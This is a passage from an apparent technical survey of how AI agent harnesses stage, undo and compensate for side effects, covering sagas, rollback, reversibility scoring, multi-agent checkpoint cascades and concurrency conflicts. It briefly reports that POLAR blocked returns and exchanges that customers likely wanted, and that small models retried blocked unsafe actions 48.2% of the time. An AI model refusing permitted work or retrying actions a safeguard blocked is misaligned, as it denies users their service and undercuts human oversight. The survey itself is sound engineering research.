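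ACRFence, a system proposed by Zheng, Yang and colleagues, would use a second language model to compare each request the agent makes after a restore with the requests in the log. If the new request has the same purpose as a logged one, ACRFence would return the recorded reply without sending the request again. If the recipient or amount has changed, it would block the request and show the agent the earlier one, and the agent would have to declare a new branch of work before continuing. The researchers have not built ACRFence yet. The second model could mistake a new request for a repeat, or a repeat for a new request. If Bob was owed two payments of $500, the first kind of mistake would leave him $500 short.

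### Holding effects until the work passes a check

Keys prevent duplicates, but they do nothing about an email that was wrong the first time. For that, the harness can hold effects back, a method called staging:

1. The agent's changes go to a separate copy of the data, called shadow state. Later reads come from this copy, so the agent sees its own changes and nobody else does.
2. Outgoing actions go into an outbox, a list of pending effects with their recipients, contents and keys.
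3. When the agent has finished, a verifier checks the changes and the pending effects together.
4. If they pass, the harness makes the changes permanent and releases the effects. If they fail, it discards both.

In the customer-database example, the agent would convert the postcodes on a database branch while the emails waited in the outbox. If a check found the missing zeros, the harness could delete both the branch and the emails before any customer received one.

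*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) works this way for whole tasks. It also records which earlier results the agent used to produce each new one, because steps that look harmless can combine into a harmful action. For example, an agent investigating an outage may read a log that contains a secret key, summarise the log and post the summary to a chat channel. A filter that searches the message only for the exact key could miss a reworded version, but Cordon can trace the message back to the log.

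A crash can interrupt the release itself, so Cordon writes a list of every change and pending effect before releasing anything. After a restart, it uses the list to finish or reverse the local changes. It does not resend an email that may already have gone out unless it has evidence that the earlier attempt failed. If the crash left a command partly finished, a person has to review it.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows, which combined nine kinds of existing defence with five kinds of harm, such as leaking a secret through a command or deleting many files. Without protection, the agent caused the harm in all 45. Methods modelled on the existing defences stopped the harm in 14 workflows, detected it too late in five and missed it in 26, while Cordon stopped it in all 45.

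The result is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers designed the workflows around the kinds of harm Cordon's rules cover and used simplified versions of the other defences. Every workflow was risky, so the test could not show how often Cordon blocks harmless work. To check that, they ran parts of two standard benchmarks, where success was about the same with and without Cordon. Cordon's rules mostly concern security, so they would not catch a script that strips zeros from postcodes unless someone had added a check for it.

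Discarding staged changes is fast. In 15 trials, Cordon's rollback took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent could continue correctly every time. Git's `restore` and `reset` commands took 11 to 12 milliseconds and left so many changes behind that the agent could never continue. Adding git's cleanup command let it continue in 12 of the 15 trials. Running the faulty step, rolling back and checking the result took a total of 179 milliseconds with Cordon and 100 to 111 with git. Cordon also copies the working directory before each command, which takes longer for larger projects. When a person approved each risky action, the average task took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6.

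### Atomix and different kinds of effect

Holding every action until the end can slow an agent down or leave it without information it needs. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) holds back only some of them. Suppose an agent books a hotel, a flight and a car and then emails the traveller a confirmation. Atomix makes the bookings at once, because it can cancel them later, possibly for a fee. It holds the email and gives the agent a placeholder reply that the message is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings and deletes the email.

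Atomix groups actions that have to succeed or fail together, and it commits a group in stages:

1. It records everything the group reads and changes.
2. It seals the group, after which the agent cannot add any more actions to it.
3. It waits until all earlier groups that use the same resources have finished. If groups 5 and 7 both involve the same booking, group 7 has to wait for group 5.
4. It cancels the group if anything the agent read has changed in the meantime, and the agent tries again with the new data.
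5. It runs any extra check that the developer has supplied, then releases the held actions.

The researchers counted how many emails were still sent when a group should have been cancelled, for example because a tool had failed or the agent had chosen a different plan.

| Method | Unwanted emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Acting at once and compensating afterwards | 400 |
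| Restoring a checkpoint and replaying | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email tool wrongly labelled as reversible | 300 |

All the methods delivered all 500 valid emails. Two other methods that hold emails back also blocked all the unwanted ones, but they needed more code for each tool. Atomix's advantage over replay was in holding back irreversible actions. It did not clearly complete more tasks. On simulated retail customer-service tasks where 30% of tool calls failed, Atomix completed 57% and replay completed 53%, a difference that could easily be chance.

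That advantage depends on correct labels, as the last row of the table shows. It also depends on a correctness check, the content of which Mohammadi and colleagues leave to the developer. Without that check, Atomix would hold the email with the wrong login link until the rest of the group had succeeded, then send it to everyone.

### When the world changes before release

Staging lengthens the time between a decision and its effect, so more can change in between. A customer might close an account while an email about it sits in the outbox. The harness therefore has to check again at release that the action is still appropriate.

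One method is to compare version numbers. The harness saves the version number of a record when the agent reads it and cancels the action if the number has changed. This is safe but too strict, because even an irrelevant change, such as a new phone number, cancels the action. The alternative is to check only the conditions that matter, such as whether the account is still open and the email address is the same.

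*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 16 operations in a PostgreSQL database, such as deleting files and granting access. When another program made a harmless change just before the action, the version check blocked the action 80% of the time and the condition check never did. Neither method let through an action that broke a listed condition. The paper also tested five hazards that were not on the list, such as an expired approval. The condition check missed all five, while the version check caught three because they changed the record itself.

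The harness itself also has to track the version number. In tests where the harness used the number the model wrote in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe action. Some models often wrote the wrong number, which sometimes happened to match the new version.

The check and the action have to happen as a single operation, or something can change between them. In one test, an agent deleted a file just as another program was adding a reference to it. A rule against deleting files with references failed in all 100 trials, because the database looked for references before the other program had finished adding one. Making the agent and the other program lock the file's record first prevented every unsafe deletion.

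An agent can retry an unsafe action after the harness blocks it. Small open models retried 48.2% of blocked actions when the harness reported only that the version had changed and showed them a possibly outdated record. They retried 1.6% when the harness named the failed condition and gave the current value.

Permission can also expire or be withdrawn before an action takes effect. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) proposes that an approval must still be valid when the effect occurs and must cover that exact effect. According to the paper, LangChain and the OpenHands toolkit carry out approved calls without checking the approval again. If a manager approves the 40,000 emails in the morning and withdraws the approval at noon, such a system would still send them in the afternoon.

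### When staging is impossible

Staging does not work if the agent needs a real reply to choose its next step. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of an agent that negotiates for a user. The agent has to make an offer to find out how the other side will respond, and a placeholder reply from the harness would not provide that information.

Some services offer a way around this by letting an agent ask for a quote without buying anything, or place a hold on a hotel room that expires if nobody confirms it. Where neither option exists, the agent has to act and, if necessary, offset the effect afterwards. The harness can still check each offer before it goes out and limit how much the agent may promise.

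Large batches are a middle case because the agent can release part of the batch first. It could send its email to 20 customers and wait for replies or failed logins before sending it to the other 39,980. This does not undo the 20 emails, but it can reveal a wrong link before the other customers receive it.

### Eight ways for effects to go wrong

A workflow can leave the world in a bad state even if every tool call succeeds. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent with a travel budget of €1,500 that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget. The agent cancels the hotel and is left with a non-refundable flight.

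The researchers list eight such anomalies. The table applies all of them to a trip.

| Anomaly | Example | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | The airline's reply gets lost, and the agent books a second ticket | A key that identifies repeated requests |
| Missing effect | The reply gets lost, and the agent confirms the trip although no ticket exists | A way to look up the outcome |
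| Orphaned compensation | The reply gets lost, and the agent claims a refund for a ticket it may never have bought | Looking up the outcome before asking for a refund |
| Residue | The agent cancels the trip but cannot return the flight | A temporary hold or a reliable cancellation |
| Premature effect | The agent buys the flight before the manager approves the trip, and the manager refuses | A quote or a temporary hold |
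| Contaminated plan | The agent invites guests to a hotel that it had reserved under another plan and then cancelled | Tracking which actions depend on which |
| Conflicting effects | One agent changes the dates of a booking while another cancels it | A fixed order for changes to the same booking |
| Phantom compensation | The agent cancels a meeting, but a client has already bought a ticket to attend it | Control over who sees the plan before it is final |

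Duplicated effects, missing effects and orphaned compensation all begin when the agent doesn't know whether an action worked. It then repeats the action, assumes that it worked or tries to reverse it, and any of these can be wrong. The catalogue of eight anomalies leaves out planning mistakes, such as booking a hotel in the wrong city, so a workflow can avoid all eight and still do the wrong thing.

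Trofimov and Novikov compared six agent systems with this list, including Atomix and Cordon, and none covers all of it. They also argue, without formal proofs so far, that a harness cannot get past four limits if the tools themselves offer no help:

- If a tool gives no reliable way to learn or settle an outcome, the harness cannot finish every workflow and also rule out these errors. It can wait, but then the workflow may never end.
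- If two irreversible actions conflict, the harness has no general way to repair the result. It has to put them in order beforehand.
- Once an outsider has reacted to a message, withdrawing the message does not reverse the reaction.
- The harness cannot release irreversible actions on several services as a single unit. If it sends a payment and the email system then fails, it can neither take back the payment nor be sure of delivering the email. Atomix has this limit too, and reports such cases to a person.

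### What tools reveal about their effects

To handle an action correctly, a harness needs to know what kind of effect it has. The Model Context Protocol lets a tool's developer add four optional labels for whether the tool only reads data, can destroy data, is safe to call repeatedly and deals with the outside world. Nobody enforces these labels, and they omit most of what the table above requires, such as how to look up an outcome or cancel an action. The label for safe repetition doesn't include an idempotency key.

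Trofimov and Novikov collected the labels of 98,291 tools from the protocol's official registry in July 2026, without running them. About 74% had at least one label, but one publisher that labels all its tools accounted for 45% of the total. Excluding that publisher, 52.8% had at least one label.

The destructiveness label matters most for deciding what to hold back, but it applies only to tools that can change data. Only 12.9% of the tools had an applicable label, and 3.1% had one that marked them as destructive. Excluding the large publisher hardly changes these shares. The other tools are not necessarily dangerous, since more than half were marked as read-only. The survey covers only the 4,838 remote servers that returned a list of tools, and some tools may prevent duplicates without being labeled as doing so.

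About 26% of the tools had no labels. A harness that released all their calls immediately could let an irreversible action through, while one that held them all would also hold lookups whose results the agent needs to continue. A developer therefore has to work out the effects of each unlabeled tool and write its label by hand. The Atomix test shows how many emails can escape when that label is wrong.

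## Undoing released effects with compensating actions

Once an effect has left the sandbox, the harness can only offset it with another action, such as a cancellation, a refund or a corrected email. In the 1980s, database researchers worked out how to organise such actions for jobs that took too long to run as a single transaction.

### Transactions and long tasks

A transaction is a group of operations that a database treats as one. When a bank moves £100 between two accounts, the database makes both changes or neither. Transactions have four properties, known by the initials ACID: atomicity (all or nothing), consistency (the result satisfies the database's rules), isolation (half-finished work is hidden from other transactions) and durability (finished work survives a crash). Databases commonly provide isolation by locking the records in use, so other transactions must wait. If a transaction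 covers several databases, a coordinator first checks whether each one can make its change. The databases that are ready keep their records locked until the coordinator sends them all an instruction to go ahead or cancel. This procedure is called two-phase commit.

Locks do little harm if they last a few milliseconds, but an agent's task can take hours, including time spent waiting for a person to reply. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) notes that long transactions can slow a system severely and cause cascading rollbacks, where cancelling one transaction forces others to cancel too. An agent also works with separate companies, and an airline will not let an outside program lock its seat records for hours.

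### Sagas

In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting a long transaction into a series of short ones, which they called a saga. Each step takes effect as soon as it finishes, so the saga holds no locks between steps. Each step T also has a compensating step C that offsets it. If the fourth step fails, the system runs the compensating steps for the first three in reverse order:

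```
T1, T2, T3, T4 fails, C3, C2, C1
```

The sequence of compensating actions matters because later steps often depend on earlier ones. If an agent creates a customer account and then places an order under it, it has to cancel the order before it can delete the account.

A saga gives up isolation, so other people can see and react to a step before the saga has finished, and compensating for that step does not undo their reactions. A compensating step also rarely restores the exact earlier state. For example, a cancelled booking leaves a record and perhaps a fee.

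Suppose an agent books a trip in three steps:

1. a hotel for €600, with free cancellation until 6 p.m.;
2. a flight for €300, which is non-refundable apart from €40 in taxes;
3. a rental car, which turns out to be unavailable.

The agent now works backwards. It cancels the flight and loses €260. It then tries to cancel the hotel, but the hotel's website returns an error. If a retry succeeds before 6 p.m., the total loss is still €260. Otherwise it is €860.

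If the agent had tried to book the car before the flight, the failure would have cost nothing, so it makes sense to leave the step that is hardest to undo until last. Undoing steps in strict reverse order can also do harm. If the airline's website had been down, the agent could have missed the hotel's deadline while waiting to cancel the flight. The two bookings don't depend on each other, so it could safely have cancelled the hotel first.

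Compensations become likely to fail in long sagas. If each of ten compensating steps works 95% of the time, independently of the others, all ten work only 60% of the time. One retry for each step raises that to 97.5%. But a retried refund can pay out twice, so compensating steps need idempotency keys as much as the original steps.

There is little evidence on how agents handle such failures. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) lists five points at which a fault can interrupt an agent's work, including during compensation. Its experiments cover three of these points, but not compensation. Keeping a log of actions was not enough in these experiments. After a lost reply, a recovery system with a log, but without compensating actions or a way to look up outcomes, duplicated effects in 51.7% of runs, compared with 53.3% for plain retries. The models in that test were small, with three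 and eight billion parameters.

### Writing the compensations into the plan

Ordinary business software follows a fixed workflow, so a programmer can write a compensating action for every step in advance. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, and Perera and colleagues argue that no developer could anticipate every path.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) deals with this by settling the plan before carrying out any of it. In the paper's example, a language model plans a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne on a $5,000 budget. Once the user approves the plan, the system turns it into five bookings (the flight out, a hotel in Berlin, a train, a hotel in Cologne and the flight home) and pairs each with a cancellation. It also records which bookings depend on which. After a failure, it uses that record to decide what to cancel, then replans only the affected part of the trip.

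Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on four scheduling problems in March 2025 and described the results, but gave no success rates. In one problem, a group of friends has to get from an airport to a wedding, and at 1 p.m. an accident triples all travel times to and from the airport. DeepSeek R1, working alone, scheduled a driver to leave for the airport at 1:05, although under the original schedule he had already arrived there at 12:40. SagaLLM keeps a permanent log of completed actions to prevent this kind of mistake. These problems mostly test replanning, and none requires the system to get money back from an airline.

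### Looking up the compensations after a failure

RAC, the system by Perera and colleagues, needs no plan. It logs every tool call, and when one fails, it does the following:

1. It retries the call if the error looks temporary.
2. If that fails, it asks a language model for another tool that could do the same job.
3. If that fails too, it goes through the log in reverse order and compensates every completed call.
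4. It adds a summary of what happened to the agent's context.

A developer can list the compensating tools in the agent's settings, or a tool's author can name its counterpart in the tool's Model Context Protocol description. If neither has done so, RAC uses a language model to find a compensating tool. RAC also has to find the right inputs for it, such as the confirmation number that the airline returned with the booking.

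If RAC finds no compensating tool, it treats the call as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this rule because an error for every call without a counterpart would disrupt harmless work, such as printing a line of text. But under this rule, RAC also treats an email as harmless if there is no tool for unsending it. In the published algorithm, the rollback stops at the first compensating action that fails, and RAC reports the error to the user. In the trip example, an error from the airline would therefore leave the hotel booked as well.

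The researchers tested RAC with Gemini 2.5 Flash on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. RAC succeeded on 97% of airline tasks, 100% of retail tasks and 99% of telecom tasks, compared with 82%, 90% and 45% for the same kind of agent without RAC. SagaLLM's success rates were close to RAC's, but the benchmark also counts a run as a success if the agent declines the task and leaves no side effects. SagaLLM completed only 2% of the telecom tasks, while RAC completed 99%.

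The researchers then added three problems with failures that the instructions did not mention. The table shows successes out of three runs, first for Gemini 2.5 Flash and then for GPT-5.4.

| Problem | Plain agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine breaks down temporarily | 0; 0 | 3; 3 | 1; 1 | 3; 3 |
| A machine breaks down for good | 0; 3 | 0; 3 | 2; 0 | 3; 3 |
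| The third of three flight bookings always fails | 0; 0 | 0; 0 | 1; 0 | 2; 0 |

The flight problem is the only one that requires the agent to undo earlier successful actions, and every system failed it with the stronger model. Even with Gemini, RAC made an average of 15 compensating calls per run when two cancellations would have been enough. A language model chose the compensating actions in these runs, so a list written by a developer might have worked better.

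SagaLLM's results come from a modified version, because Perera and colleagues could not get the published code to run. With no limit on tokens or replanning, this version used five million tokens on the permanent breakdown and made 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it stopped. Perera and colleagues say RAC uses 1.5 to 8 times less time and fewer tokens than such planning systems on complex problems, but it used about twice as many tokens as SagaLLM on the flight problem.

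### Allowing only actions that have an undo

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a system that repairs faults in cloud services, has a stricter rule. It rejects any command that has no undo operation. It can also replace a destructive command with a safer one, for example by moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.

STRATUS measures the state of the service with a severity score:

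severity = w₁ × (alerts) + w₂ × (broken service guarantees) + w₃ × (unhealthy machines)

The weights w are positive, and a complete outage counts as infinitely severe. Each repair then works as follows:

1. The system records the current state and lets only one agent make changes.
2. A repair agent runs up to 20 commands, and the system puts each change on a stack together with the state it replaced.
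3. If the severity is no higher than at the start, the changes stay. Otherwise an undo agent takes the changes off the stack one by one, newest first, and restores the earlier states.

The undo agent works through the stack without making its own judgements. This suits cloud platforms such as Kubernetes, where an operator describes the desired state and the platform creates it, so restoring an old description undoes most changes.

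STRATUS waits until the end of a repair to judge it, because a good repair often makes things worse temporarily. In one of the paper's examples, moving work off a faulty machine raises the severity from 12 to 18 before it falls to 9, and STRATUS keeps the repair. In another, a faulty software version raises the severity from 15 to 30, and STRATUS undoes the change.

Chen, Pan and colleagues prove that the severity after each repair attempt never exceeds its level when STRATUS detected the fault, because each attempt either ends at the same or lower severity or returns the system to its starting state. The proof assumes that undo is exact and that no other agent is making changes, but the researchers acknowledge that a perfect undo is not always practical. Customers would also notice the problem while the severity was at 30, even if it later returned to 15. The guarantee covers only damage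 that the severity score measures. If a repair stripped the zeros from a table of postcodes without raising an alert, STRATUS would keep the change.

On two sets of cloud-repair problems, STRATUS succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents, using models such as GPT-4o. The researchers credit much of this to its ability to undo a failed repair and try another. The survey *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) notes that the evidence for undoing and retrying repairs, and for similar practices, comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

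### Saving old values as the agent overwrites them

A compensating action is most reliable when it restores recorded data, because nobody has to guess what the opposite of an action is. Planarian does this for databases. Guo and colleagues place a program called a proxy between the agent and the database, and the proxy turns each request that changes data into three:

1. Save a copy of the rows that the request will change.
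2. Carry out the request.
3. Record the keys of the rows that it affected.

All three run in one short transaction, so the database can't change a row without saving its old value. The proxy then adds a compensating action to a log. To roll back, the proxy works backward through the log to the chosen checkpoint, restoring changed and deleted rows and removing new ones. In the customer-database example, it would restore every postcode exactly. The proxy rejects requests that it cannot make reversible.

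Planarian also keeps the database and the sandbox consistent with each other. Before a snapshot, it waits for running tool calls to finish and blocks new ones. It then freezes the sandbox, saves the files and processes, and records its position in the log. A checkpoint becomes available only if every part succeeds. During a rollback, Planarian stops the sandbox, undoes the database changes with compensating actions, restores the files, and then restarts the processes.

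The method assumes that nobody else changes the same data, because restoring an old row would also erase other people's later edits to it. Planarian also can't run two branches of a task against a database that offers only compensation, because undoing one branch could damage the other. Each type of service needs its own rules for reversing requests, and Guo and colleagues have written them only for SQL databases.

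Planarian added 3% to the total time in a test on 50 database tasks. The test replayed recorded requests, took a snapshot after each one, and rolled back both the sandbox and the database. Requests to the database took 1.3 times as long, but this accounted for less than 0.3 percentage points of the overhead. The rest came from the rollbacks and from snapshots taken when the agent sent several requests in a row, because these snapshots could not run while the agent waited for the model. In the earlier tests without remote data, the overhead was 1% to 3%. The replays show that the method is fast, but they did not test how well an agent would use it after a real mistake.

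In Planarian's most striking result, an agent that could return to an earlier point after losing scored 15 times as high in a Mario game within 100 steps as one without state management. In Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft, it scored 1.4 times as high. Some of the gain came from taking snapshots, which changes the timing of the game. A version that took snapshots but never rolled back scored higher than the plain agent but lower than the full system. The games ran inside the sandbox, so they tested local rollback and did not test compensation.

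| System | Who supplies the compensating action | When | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| SagaLLM | A language model | Before the first booking | The plan covers what actually happens |
| RAC | A developer, a tool's author or a language model | Before the run, or during the rollback | Every call with side effects has a compensating tool |
| STRATUS | Fixed rules in the harness | As each command runs | The undo is exact, and the score measures the damage |
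| Planarian | The proxy | As each request runs | Nobody else changes the same data |

### Telling in advance whether an action can be undone

A harness can avoid some of these problems if it knows, before running an action, whether that action can be undone. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) builds on two older approaches. In classical planning, where a program searches for a series of actions that reaches a goal, an action is reversible if further actions can restore the state before it. Moving a file is therefore reversible, unlike deleting its only copy. Later work distinguished actions that are always reversible from those that are only sometimes reversible. Checking this requires a complete description of what every action does, which few business services provide.

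The other approach is to learn from experience. Grinsztajn and colleagues proposed in 2021 to train a model to judge which of two situations comes first. If a vase is always whole before it is broken and never whole again afterwards, breaking it is probably irreversible. This method needs no description of the actions, but it needs many examples, and an agent may use a particular business tool only once.

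POLAR relies on a person to write down how each tool's effects can be undone. Each entry has a confidence w between 0 and 1, which determines its score.

| How the effect can be undone | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Another tool reverses it exactly | Setting a flag that another tool clears | w |
| The same tool reverses it while some condition holds | Changing the number of bags on a reservation | w, or 0 if the condition fails |
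| Another action offsets it at a cost | Changing a flight and paying the difference in fare | w × (1 − loss) |
| It uses up something irreplaceable | Spending a single-use certificate | 0 |
| It reaches someone outside the system | Emailing a certificate | 0 |

Before the agent changes anything, POLAR looks for a series of steps that would undo the proposed calls. It refuses the calls if it finds no complete series or if the series scores below 0.80. The series gets the score of its weakest step, so one irreversible step is enough for a refusal. But the score doesn't account for small losses that accumulate. Ten changes that score 0.81 each also score 0.81 together, although the customer would pay ten fees. POLAR also doesn't test whether the undo steps would work.

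Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench with six models and three types of task, planning 150 runs for each combination of model and task type. POLAR raised the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, in only 8 of the 18 combinations. In the airline tasks, the four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18, but the strongest, Qwen3.5-27B, fell from 0.660 to 0.541. In the retail tasks, gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges in these tasks, though customers may well have asked for them.

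The gains may not come from POLAR's reasoning about reversibility. In another test with Qwen3-8B on the airline tasks, POLAR accepted only exact inverses. The airline tools have no exact inverses, so POLAR blocked nearly every change, yet the score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. For a weak agent that makes many wrong changes, blocking nearly all changes seems to work about as well as choosing which to block.

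An action's reversibility also doesn't indicate whether the action is right. POLAR would refuse to send the 40,000 customer emails even if the link in them were correct. A low score is probably more useful as a reason to ask someone first, and POLAR has a mode that requests the user's consent instead of refusing. Kang and colleagues withheld the results for that mode because their records of the runs conflicted.

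## The domino effect when several agents roll back

When several agents share a task, a rollback can return one agent to a point before it sent messages that the others have relied on. They then have to roll back too, which can undo more messages, and in the worst case every agent returns to the start. Computer scientists call this the domino effect, a term that goes back to *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (Randell, 1978), a paper first published in 1975.

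### How one rollback spreads

Suppose three agents share the customer-database migration. Agent A plans the new tables, agent B writes the conversion scripts and agent C tests them. They start from checkpoints A0, B0 and C0, and each then saves checkpoints independently of the others.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | B asks A which postcode format the new system uses (message 1) |
| 2 | A saves A1 |
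| 3 | C tells B which test records it will use (message 2) |
| 4 | B saves B1 |
| 5 | A tells C which columns to test (message 3) |
| 6 | C saves C1 |
| 7 | B tells A that the script is ready (message 4) |
| 8 | A saves A2 |
| 9 | C tells B that two records failed the test (message 5) |
| 10 | B saves B2 |
| 11 | C crashes |

The harness restores C from C1, and the rollback spreads:

1. C returns to C1, which cancels message 5. B2 contains that message, so B cannot use B2.
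2. B returns to B1, which cancels message 4. A2 contains it.
3. A returns to A1, which cancels message 3. C1 contains it.
4. C returns to C0, which cancels message 2. B1 contains it.
5. B returns to B0, which cancels message 1. A1 contains it.
6. A returns to A0.

The agents saved five checkpoints along the way and cannot use any of them.

Elnozahy and colleagues call a set of checkpoints consistent if every message recorded as received in one checkpoint is also recorded as sent in the sender's checkpoint. A consistent set can include messages that were sent but not yet received, as long as the system can still deliver them. The recovery line is the most recent consistent set, which here is A0, B0 and C0. To help the system find it, each process labels its messages with the number of its current checkpoint interval. After a failure, the system uses these labels to trace every checkpoint that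 depends on the lost work.

### Three classical remedies

The processes can coordinate their checkpoints. In the simplest version, a coordinator tells them all to stop sending messages, waits for the messages in transit to arrive, and then has each one save a checkpoint. If the three agents had done this just after time 6, C's crash would have sent them back only to that point. If one agent is in the middle of a 40-minute compilation, though, the others may have to sit idle until it can save. Other versions let processes keep working during the save, or involve only those that have exchanged messages since the last checkpoint.

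Another remedy is to have messages trigger extra checkpoints. Under one rule, a process saves right after every message it sends. C would then have saved just after time 9, and its crash would have cancelled nothing. Under another rule, a process saves before it receives a message if it has sent one since its last checkpoint. This would add four checkpoints to the example. After the crash, C would return to C1 and B to the moment before message 5, while A would keep all its work. Some of the extra checkpoints turn out to be unnecessary, and the receiver must finish saving before it acts on the message. The wait hardly matters with a 10-millisecond snapshot like DeltaBox's, but a virtual machine that takes half a minute to pause would seriously delay the conversation.

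The third remedy is to log incoming messages and other unpredictable events and replay them after a crash, as in the cash-machine example. C would restart from C1 and produce an identical message 5, so B could keep the one it had. Waiting for each log entry to reach the disk slows the system down, but then only the crashed process has to roll back. Writing the log in the background is faster, but a crash can destroy the latest entries and force other processes to roll back too.

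*Manetho* (Elnozahy and Zwaenepoel) describes a way to get most of the benefits of both. Each process keeps copies of the messages it has sent, and attaches to each new message a record of the events that led to it. After a crash, the surviving processes supply the missing records and messages. Only the crashed processes roll back, and only to their latest checkpoints. Recovery is complicated, though, and the system must be able to record and replay every unpredictable event.

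### Replaying a language model

Replay assumes that a process behaves the same way whenever it starts from the same state and receives the same inputs in the same order. Zheng, Yang and colleagues point out that a language model breaks this assumption even with its randomness turned off. If the restored agent C calls the model again, it might test different records and report three failures, while B would still be working from the earlier report of two.

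The remedy is to read the recorded model responses and tool results back from a log, as AgentRewind does. With several agents, the harness also has to log the order in which messages arrive. Waiting for each entry to reach the disk slows the agents very little, because a model takes seconds to write a response and a disk usually takes milliseconds to store it.

Replay reproduces mistakes as well, so it helps only with crashes. A false report calls for a different kind of recovery.

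### Which agents must go back when a finding is false

Suppose A tells the others that every postcode has five digits, and this later turns out to be false. B wrote its script assuming it was true. C received the same message but checked the original table. A fourth agent, D, has been moving invoices and never used the postcodes. Rolling all four back to before the message would be safe, but it would throw away good work by C and D. The rollback only needs to discard A's claim, B's script and anything built on that script.

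To work this out, the harness needs a record of what each result depends on. It has to treat shared files and memory as messages. If B reads the false claim in a file that A wrote, B depends on A even though they never communicated directly.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, tested this kind of repair on agents that keep memories between sessions. Once someone has identified a false memory, their system:

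1. marks every result that used it, directly or indirectly, but not results that merely came later;
2. keeps a marked result if it also has support from an unaffected source;
3. deletes the false memory and sets aside memories derived from it that it identifies as unsupported;
4. reruns the affected steps needed for the final answer.

On 150 constructed cases, the system recovered the right answer 85.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% for repairs directed by a language-model judge, and made 41.8% fewer model calls. But when the repaired memory was used again, the failure came back in 26.6% of cases, compared with 12.1% for the judge-directed repairs. The narrower repair evidently left more bad information behind, possibly because the test for support is lenient. For example, a plan that sets both a destination and a budget survives even if a good source supports only the destination.

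Truth-maintenance systems used this idea in the 1970s, recording the reasons for each belief and withdrawing the belief when its reasons failed. *DeepRewind* (2026) applies the same principle to research agents, linking claims, plans and draft passages to the assumptions behind them. *Dittany* (2026) does something similar for teams of agents, where other work is often still useful when one chain of results is damaged.

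Few systems keep such records. *Always-On Agents* reports that the vast majority of the systems it surveyed could not identify a limited set of decisions to repair after an agent had acted on a bad memory. Records can also be too broad to help. An agent that searches a whole repository has technically read every file in it, so a strict rule would treat the agent as dependent on everyone who ever changed any of them.

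### A catalogue of conflicts

Agents that share data can conflict even if none of them rolls back. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* defines five kinds of conflict. The table applies them to the migration.

| Anomaly | Example | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Stale generation | A changes the postcode format while B is writing a script for the old one | Checking, before B saves, that what it read is still current |
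| Causal cascade | A withdraws its plan, but B's script based on the plan stays | Cancelling everything that depends on the withdrawn plan |
| Tool-effect reordering | An agent issues an announcement and then a correction, and the correction goes out first | Releasing effects in the order the agent issued them |
| Phantom tool | B plans to use an export tool that someone removes before the call | Checking the tool again, or fixing its version in advance |
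| Split view | Two agents read different copies of a record and see different values | Reading from one main copy |

A causal cascade occurs when a system cancels an operation but keeps work that depends on it. To prevent this, the paper's system records every earlier operation that a result depends on, directly or indirectly, so it can find everything to cancel in a single pass. The paper replayed sessions from three families of models, in which a supervising model withdrew its plan in 0%, 15.5% and 44.5% of sessions, depending on the family. In all 120 sessions with a withdrawal, an unprotected system kept work based on the withdrawn plan, while the protected system did so in none of them.

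The paper also gives computer-checked proofs that its prevention methods work in formal models of the systems. The proofs cover only the reads and writes that a system records.

A conflict does not always change the outcome. In the paper's tests, the share of an agent's decisions that up-to-date information would have changed ranged from none, for an agent producing work independently, to all, for one assessing other agents' work. To prevent conflicts, agents can check for changes before saving, which added about 8% to the tokens on one workload, or lock shared data, which raised the cost to as much as 1.6 times the original with GPT-4o and 2.3 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

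Researchers disagree about how common such conflicts are. *Position* (2026) argues that many failures of multi-agent systems are concurrency problems, and cites a study that attributed 36.9% of failures to misalignment between agents. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* regards those failures as mostly problems of reasoning and coordination, and says that current benchmarks rarely make agents compete for shared data. Its best example from deployed software is a lost update in deer-flow, ByteDance's agent application. In a lost update, two writers start from the same version of some data and the second silently erases the first one's change.

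### CoAgent: repairing work instead of restarting it

Cancelling everything an agent did after an outdated read can waste minutes of work. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that instead tells the agent what has changed and lets it repair the affected part.

In the paper's main example, agent A repairs three cloud services that are running a faulty software version. Agent B sets up a trial copy of one of them, which will later receive a small share of live traffic. B reads the service's version before A repairs it, and A lists the services before B's copy exists. Both agents report success, but the copy runs the faulty version. If they had worked one after the other, in either order, the copy would have run a working version. Giving each agent its own services to change would not have helped, because they never changed the same service.

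CoAgent works as follows:

1. It fixes an order for the agents in advance, as if they were going to take turns, but lets them all run at once.
2. Every tool declares what it reads and changes. Reversible changes come with an undo action prepared beforehand.
3. An agent sees changes by agents earlier in the order, but not by later ones.
4. If an earlier agent changes something that a later agent has already read, CoAgent notifies the later agent, which decides whether the change matters and redoes only the affected steps.
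5. If changes to the same object arrive in the wrong order, CoAgent undoes them where necessary and applies them in the right order.
6. Irreversible actions, such as payments, wait until all earlier agents have finished.

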